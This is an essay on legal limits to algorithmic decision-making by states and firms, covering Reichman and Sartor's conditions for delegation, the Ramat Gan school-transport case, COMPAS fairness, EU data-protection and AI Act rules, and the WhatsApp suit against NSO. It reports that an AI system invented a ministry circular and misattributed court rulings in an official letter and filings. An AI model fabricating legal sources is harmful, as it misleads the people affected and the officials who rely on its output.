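Legal competence concerns who may decide. A power covers certain matters, people, places and periods, and legal systems usually divide powers among several bodies so that each can check the others. Reichman and Sartor observe that algorithms "are designed to integrate and optimise", and they wonder whether a state would have to build algorithms to check its other algorithms. They are especially concerned about private firms that own the data or the software, because a state that relies on such a firm may have passed some of its power to a company that no statute names.

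It is also unclear what a program designed to give people due process would look like. The law treats some grounds for a decision as irrelevant or illegitimate, and officials are expected to give the others proper weight. A learned model can easily cause problems here. If it raises a claimant's fraud score because of a recent change of address, the office has to say whether moving house is a legitimate reason for suspicion, and a correlation between moving and fraud isn't enough to establish that.

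Proportionality is even harder to assess. An official who limits someone's rights must show that the measure serves its aim, that no milder measure would do, and that the harm doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. Data are often missing, causes are uncertain, and there is no agreed threshold at which harm "clearly" outweighs benefit. The fraud office had to set the harm to an honest claimant at 300, and any other figure would have been as open to dispute. Reichman and Sartor would still allow programs to help with this work, and a program could point out missing data or find a milder measure that nobody had thought of. But they want a person to make the final judgment.

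### Four conditions and a speeding fine

Reichman and Sartor conclude that, for now, a state may delegate decisions extensively to machines only if the norm is clear, its application is technical, the matter is fairly minor, and the facts of the case are simple and verifiable. The person affected must also be able to appeal, perhaps to other machines first but ultimately to a human.

The conditions that norms be clear and facts simple mostly reflect what machines could do in 2021, so better models might justify relaxing them. The conditions that stakes be minor and that there be a right of appeal to a human rest largely on principle, so they would still apply however well a model scored on tests.

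An ordinary speeding fine meets all four conditions, so nobody needs to look at each fine before it goes out. "Over 50 km/h" leaves little to interpret, the fine is small, the photograph and speed reading can be checked, and the driver can contest the fine before a person. A learned model may read the number plate, the sort of peripheral, factual task that Reichman and Sartor are happy to leave to machine learning.

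The appeal matters even here, because a driver taking a badly injured passenger to hospital may have a good excuse that the camera can't record. The automated decision leaves out such exceptions, so they have to be considered on appeal. The same fine can also be more serious for some people, such as a taxi driver who is one offence away from losing a licence.

Some legal scholars would go further and personalise the law, for example by giving skilful drivers a higher speed limit. Reichman and Sartor call the idea highly speculative. It would also undermine their first condition, because each driver's limit would depend on a prediction about that driver's skill, and a driver could hardly dispute a speeding fine without disputing the prediction.

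### The refusal in Ramat Gan

The Israeli Supreme Court's *Appeal Petition/Administrative Claim 63194-08-25 Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026) shows what can happen when these conditions are not met. It concerned a boy in special education who spends eight days of every fortnight with his mother and six with his father. In 2023 the father moved to a flat six or seven kilometres from the school and asked the city of Ramat Gan for school transport from there. The city agreed but reversed its decision in September, saying that the mother had custody.

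The father tried again in April 2025, this time through a lawyer, and the city refused again. Its letter quoted three sections of a Ministry of Education circular and relied on three court rulings. The lawyer couldn't find the circular, and the ministry said it didn't know of it. An AI system had invented both the circular and the quotations. When the Supreme Court looked up the rulings, it found that some didn't contain what the city had attributed to them.

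After the father petitioned a court, the city agreed to provide the transport, which left only legal costs in dispute. The city kept citing invented or misdescribed rulings in its filings, even after the Supreme Court asked it about its use of AI.

The case does not fit Reichman and Sartor's conditions well. The parties disagreed about how shared custody affects the right to transport, and a special-needs pupil's journey to school is not a minor matter. An appeal was available, but using it required a lawyer, an inquiry to the ministry and a petition.

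The facts about the boy were easy enough to verify. The problem was the law, which the third condition doesn't cover. The omission made sense in 2021, when people typed the rules into an application algorithm and could look them up afterwards. A language model may supply the rule as well as apply it, so the condition now has to cover legal sources too.

Vice President Noam Sohlberg, who wrote the lead judgment of 22 March 2026, called such a decision arbitrary. In Israeli law, an authority acts arbitrarily when it uses its power without considering the facts and reasons before it. Sohlberg thought an authority that relied blindly on an AI system had in effect exercised no discretion. It could hardly have met its duty to give reasons either. As long as these systems sometimes invent things, officials may use them to help make a decision but must check both the decision and the reasons for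 it.

Sohlberg was also concerned that most people who receive an orderly letter full of legal references will accept it and never discover any errors. Those with the least knowledge and money are the least likely to challenge it. Authorities therefore have little incentive to be careful, so Sohlberg concluded that courts should review such decisions more strictly and grant substantial remedies. The court ordered the city to pay 30,000 shekels in costs.

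These were preliminary remarks in a dispute about costs. *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI*, on the legal website law.co.il, lists transparency among the new duties, but Sohlberg wrote that Israeli law did not yet impose a duty to disclose the use of AI, and only suggested that one might make sense. The court also left open whether a system more reliable than human professionals could decide alone, because it didn't need to settle that question. The argument from principle is an answer to it.

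Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz agreed with the result but thought the problem might sometimes be more fundamental and concern the authority's power to decide. A public body may not give up its discretion or pass its powers to someone else without explicit authorisation. It may use AI as it would a calculator, a database or a drafting tool. But if the tool makes the decision, the authority may have unlawfully delegated its power, in effect to the private company that built the system. Reichman and Sartor share this worry about private firms.

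It's not obvious that this happened in Ramat Gan. Kanfi-Steinitz was sure that a human would have decided differently, but the city had already refused the request in 2023, and the judgment mentions no invented sources in that year's refusal letter. Perhaps an official made the decision first and then used AI to produce the justification. In that case the city delegated only the reasons for its decision, but the father still had to argue against a circular that didn't exist.

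### Whether a human check helps

Ramat Gan had people in the loop, at least formally, since a public body sent the letter and a lawyer was responsible for the court filings. Sohlberg still counted three or four separate failures.

Kanfi-Steinitz warned against treating human oversight as a sufficient safeguard, citing research that included Ben Green's 2022 critique of policies that require it. Some supervisors trust a system's output too much (automation bias), while others reject good output without justification (algorithm aversion). Supervisors who lack the time or knowledge to find a mistake will miss it, and sometimes their intervention makes the result worse.

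Suppose, for example, that officials review every decision of the program that wrongly refuses 300 out of 10,000 good claims. They correct 100 of the wrong refusals but also overturn 150 of the 9,700 correct approvals. The office now turns away 350 deserving families, more than the program alone would have.

Reichman and Sartor want officials to receive training on the influence of scores and profiles, and more human involvement where a decision calls for empathy, value judgments or a response to the unexpected. Kanfi-Steinitz asks more specifically that officials know a system's weaknesses, have the authority to reject its recommendations, and keep monitoring its results, for instance by comparing them with similar human decisions. Kanfi-Steinitz also wants authorities to examine whether a decision is suitable for AI before they adopt a system.

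Requiring officials to give written reasons may help less than lawyers hope. The duty is partly meant to make officials think harder, and in Katz and Zamir's experiments it affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions. An official who has a model write the reasons may formally satisfy the duty without anyone having thought harder.

The research also casts doubt on appeals from one machine to another, which Reichman and Sartor allow as a first stage. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) finds that people disagree with one another much more than models do, even when the models come from different families and receive different prompts. A second model might therefore tend to repeat the first one's answer, including its mistakes. When the Polish researchers had a language model grade the exam answers, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners.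 A claimant with an unusual case probably won't get a fresh review until the appeal reaches a human.

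## Regulating the algorithms of the state and of firms

*Algorithms and Regulation* predicts a tension in any state that uses algorithms and also has to restrain them, including its own. A benefits office that buys a fraud model, for example, becomes a customer of an industry that the rest of the state has to regulate, and the more money the model saves, the less the office will want anyone to examine it. The state also usually knows less than firms do about how their systems work, and firms can cite intellectual property or their customers' privacy when it asks for details.

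### Technical explanations and legal reasons

Reichman and Sartor trace opacity to complexity and to secrecy. A court can end secrecy by ordering a firm to hand over its code, but a large neural network would still be hard to follow. Researchers in "explainable AI" try to explain a system's output in terms people can understand.

The best way to explain a model's output depends on who wants the explanation. Suppose the fraud model gives a claimant a score of 41%, and the office checks every claim above 38%. The claimant wants to know which facts in her file raised the score, so that she can check whether they are true. It would help her to know that the score would have been 29% without her recent change of address. Her caseworker needs to know where the model tends to go wrong, perhaps with people who have just left a women's shelter. An auditor needs the whole model and the data behind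 it. Researchers can hope to answer all three, because each is asking how the system works.

A judge could not learn from any of these accounts whether moving house is a lawful ground for suspicion. An accurate explanation may even show that a decision was illegal. For example, the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits used nationality as an indicator of risk, which explains some of its scores well but does not justify any of them. Reichman and Sartor therefore distinguish a detailed explanation from a legal one, which has to give acceptable grounds and their legal sources.

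Reasons can also sound legal but have nothing to do with how anyone reached the decision, as in Ramat Gan. Software that explains a model's output after the fact carries a similar risk. If twenty facts contributed to a score, an office could show the claimant only the three that sound most legitimate.

Full disclosure isn't the solution, since a list of every calculation obscures the few that matter and may expose other people's data. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) describes the middle course taken by French law. Authorities must tell people how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, what its parameters were, which data it used and where the data came from, even if an official made the final choice.

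### The secret score in *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS is commercial software that uses a questionnaire and a criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could check the answers on the questionnaire but not how COMPAS weighed them, which the company treated as a trade secret. He argued that this violated due process.

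The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. As Reichman and Sartor report, it let judges decide how much weight to give a score and wanted them to know about the doubts over racial fairness. But it was stricter than their summary suggests. It held that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any report containing a score to carry a warning that the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors, and that the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

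The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, in which case the score added nothing to the reasons for it. But if a score does change a sentence, part of the reason for that sentence stays secret. The warnings the ruling requires don't help much, because a judge who is told that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, but not by how much, can't correct for it.

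### Two ways to be fair

The doubts about race came from ProPublica, whose reporters compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

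Both sides' calculations were correct. A hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people shows how this is possible. In each group, the program flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
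| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

The program treats the groups alike by Northpointe's measure, yet a person in group A who will stay out of trouble is four times as likely to get a false flag. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged in this example is

0.4 × *p*/(1 − *p*),

which gives 40% when *p* is 0.5 and 10% when *p* is 0.2. The gap comes entirely from the different rates of reoffending.

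An agency could close the gap by flagging more harmless people in group B, until it had wrongly flagged 320 of the 800. But then only 120 of its 440 flags in that group (27%) would be correct, and a flag would mean something different for each group. The chapter mentions an argument by Jon Kleinberg and others that an agency can calibrate a program to whatever idea of fairness its community prefers. They are right, but the community has to choose an idea first, and some people will have a fair complaint about any choice it makes.

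Reichman and Sartor get one detail of this dispute wrong. They describe ProPublica's figure as the proportion of black people wrongly predicted to reoffend "relative to all black people", but ProPublica divided only by the number of black people who did not reoffend. Calculated as the chapter describes, the rates would be 20% and 8% in the example, and about 22% and 14% in Broward County. The gap would look smaller, and the rates would no longer measure the chance that a person who does not reoffend is flagged.

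How much a false flag matters depends on its consequences. The chapter cites work by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, who want courts to look for causes of reoffending that someone can change. If a flag led to a place in a drug treatment programme instead of a longer sentence, the 200 people wrongly flagged in group A would have much less reason to complain.

### Records and scores

The example treats the reoffending figures as facts, but a court's data usually cover only the people the police caught. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 former offenders, and 300 in each commit a new crime. The police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 200 of the 300, but they arrest only 100 in the second. A model trained on arrests will rate former offenders in the first district as twice as likely to reoffend. Testing the model against the same records will appear to confirm this rating, and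 so will next year's records if the police use the model to plan their patrols.

Collecting better data has its own drawback, which Reichman and Sartor discuss under the heading of "zero price". People get many online services in exchange for personal data, and since neither the data nor the influence that firms gain over them has a price, nobody can tell whether the exchange is a good one. Consent given in such conditions doesn't mean much. Meta has since attached a price of sorts by selling Europeans ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram from late 2023, but subscribers still hand over data. People who deal with the state have even less choice, because a claimant can't take her claim to a competing benefits office.

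Reichman and Sartor also object to scores themselves, even accurate ones. In their view, a liberal democracy lets people write their own life stories, and a score passed from one office to another makes that harder. In Britain in 2020, for example, exams were cancelled and an algorithm set grades partly from each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a weak school could lose marks because of how pupils in earlier years had done. Pupils would still have had that complaint if the statistics had been better. Still, Reichman and Sartor concede that people may be worse off without scores, and they ask mainly that people be able to understand, contest and change them.

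Reichman and Sartor's extreme case is China's social credit system, which they describe as a score that rates every citizen's trustworthiness. No such national score exists. The system consists largely of blacklists, for instance of people who ignore court judgments, and of records on companies, although some cities have experimented with points. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated part of life. This limits the use of scores outside their original context, but a fraud score used only within the benefits office remains legal.

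### Data federalism

Reichman and Sartor consider it a hard question whether agencies should share data. A single government database is cheaper to run and easier to guard, and someone is more likely to notice an error in it. But it is also a more attractive target for hackers, and anyone who captures the government gets all the data. They therefore propose "data federalism", in which an agency must justify each transfer, while supervisors monitor transfers as they happen and review them later.

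In the earlier fraud example, the best policy was to fill in claimants' incomes from tax records, for a net benefit of 300,000 a year. Under data federalism, the benefits office could ask the tax authority for one figure about each claimant. If the log recorded 10,400 requests in a year with 10,000 claims, someone would have to account for the extra 400. If justifying and monitoring each request cost 5, the scheme would cost about 50,000 a year, and the policy would still be worth having. Reichman and Sartor acknowledge such costs but don't estimate them or say who would read the logs.

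Courts can impose similar checks. The Netherlands had a system called SyRI, which combined records from several agencies to find likely welfare fraud. Kastanas and Pavlidis report that the District Court of The Hague struck it down in 2020 because it lacked transparency and adequate safeguards. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump ordered federal agencies in March 2025 to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, in order to find waste and fraud. Reichman and Sartor wrote that agencies had little incentive to develop such checks, and an order of this kind reduces that incentive further.

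### What European law requires in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that need such a decision, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Reichman and Sartor conclude that a public authority needs legal authorisation before it automates decisions. They don't discuss how much depends on the word "solely". If a cursory check by an official were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, an agency could easily avoid the rule.

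The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, since the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

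This reasoning probably applies to a public office whose staff nearly always follow a score. The Court was working from a finding that poor scores almost always led to refusal, so it is unclear whether the reasoning would still apply if officials departed from the score one time in five.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a person subject to an automated decision may learn about it. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides. This gives the customer more than Loomis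 got. The explanation doesn't tell her whether the grounds for the refusal were lawful, but she can hardly challenge them without knowing what they were.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Under this wording, a firm could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Both rulings interpret the article as it stood before the proposal.

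The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for anyone who uses a high-risk system, such as one for deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Kastanas and Pavlidis list the main duties. The user must follow the supplier's instructions, make sure the input data are relevant, monitor the system, report serious incidents and have competent people oversee it. A public body must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it.

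These duties aren't in force yet. The EU postponed them when it amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new dates. The rules for the Act's list of high-risk uses, including benefits, policing and education, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The original bans have applied since February 2025, most of the remaining rules since August 2026, and some additional bans since 2 December 2026. The EU delayed the high-risk rules partly because Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

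Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Kastanas and Pavlidis see a gap in the Act, because a system it doesn't classify as high-risk is exempt from these requirements even if an agency uses it where it can do serious harm. The delay resolves neither objection, and until December 2027 people in the EU will have to rely mostly on data-protection law and national administrative law when a public body treats them badly because of a model.

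### Audits, licences, taxes and insurance

Reichman and Sartor consider how each regulatory modality might work on firms that use algorithms. They suggest that agencies could use algorithms to find illegal ones. For example, an auditing program might send a lender 1,000 loan applications twice, changing only the postcode. If 80 of the answers changed, the lender's system would be using postcodes, or something correlated with them.

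A test like this can detect a forbidden criterion, but to detect a forbidden outcome the auditor has to compare results across groups, and someone has to decide which results should be equal. A law that merely prohibits discrimination doesn't specify whether the program should flag the difference between 40% and 10% or accept the equal figures of 60%. Firms may also learn to recognise an audit. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced the pollutants in the exhaust only during the test.

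Under licensing, a system would have to meet set standards before anyone could use it, and Reichman and Sartor would apply this to state agencies too. They cite Andrew Tutt's proposal for an agency that would approve algorithms much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Unlike a medicine, a model that keeps learning changes after approval, so the regulator would have to decide how much change calls for a new licence. Someone also has to write the standards, which has been slow under the AI Act.

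The suggestion to tax opacity and subsidise explanation is more original, but harder to carry out. Suppose a lender is taxed 2 euros for each refusal it can't explain, and issues 100,000 such refusals a year. It would rather pay 50,000 euros for software that writes a plausible explanation for each one than 200,000 in tax. The state would lose that revenue, and applicants might be no better informed, since explanations can mislead, as Reichman and Sartor themselves warn. The tax would work only if someone tested whether the explanations were true.

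Insurance gives firms a reason to be careful if insurers charge less for well-tested systems. But it works best when accidents are independent, and banks that use the same scoring software will make the same mistakes at the same time. Insurers also use machine learning to set premiums, and the better they predict who will claim, the less low-risk customers contribute to the costs of high-risk ones.

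The aims of regulation can also conflict. Reichman and Sartor worry that firms with huge stores of data shut out competitors and can manipulate public opinion. Forcing such a firm to share its data might help competitors, but it would also give more firms the means to manipulate people.

### The lawsuits against NSO

Reichman and Sartor reject calls to "deregulate" algorithms because, in their view, no human activity is free of regulation. Where no special rules exist, the ordinary law of property, contract and civil wrongs still applies, and courts set the limits case by case. Their main example is the suit by Facebook and its messaging service WhatsApp against NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus.

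Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* that in May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued that October. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, of the federal court for northern California, found that NSO had broken federal and state computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, about $4 million, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users.

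The ban worried NSO more than the damages did, and the company told the court that it threatened its existence. The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during the appeal. According to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), the appeal challenges the ban, the damages and the findings of liability.

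Enforcing the ban has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that it had created 23 new accounts and sent malicious links. An investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, said the accounts matched patterns previously linked to NSO, but WhatsApp kept the details secret so that spyware makers couldn't learn how it catches them. On 16 October Hamilton denied the request because the evidence was not "clear and convincing", but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the ban.

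According to Smalley (2026) in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now objected that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". But Hamilton was refusing to let a conclusion be used against someone who couldn't see how the other side had reached it, as the Wisconsin court had allowed in *Loomis*. A private inspection by the judge, like the one the EU Court prescribed for trade secrets, might have helped WhatsApp, though NSO could still have complained that it had no chance to answer.

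The people whose phones were infected have fared worse than WhatsApp. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, sued NSO in California in 2022 over at least 226 Pegasus attacks. They wanted it to delete what it had taken and name the client who ordered the spying. A judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 30 September 2026, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*. The journalists' lawyers plan to appeal. Reichman and Sartor are right that civil liability is always there in the background, but it helps only people who can find a court willing to hear the case and can afford years of litigation.
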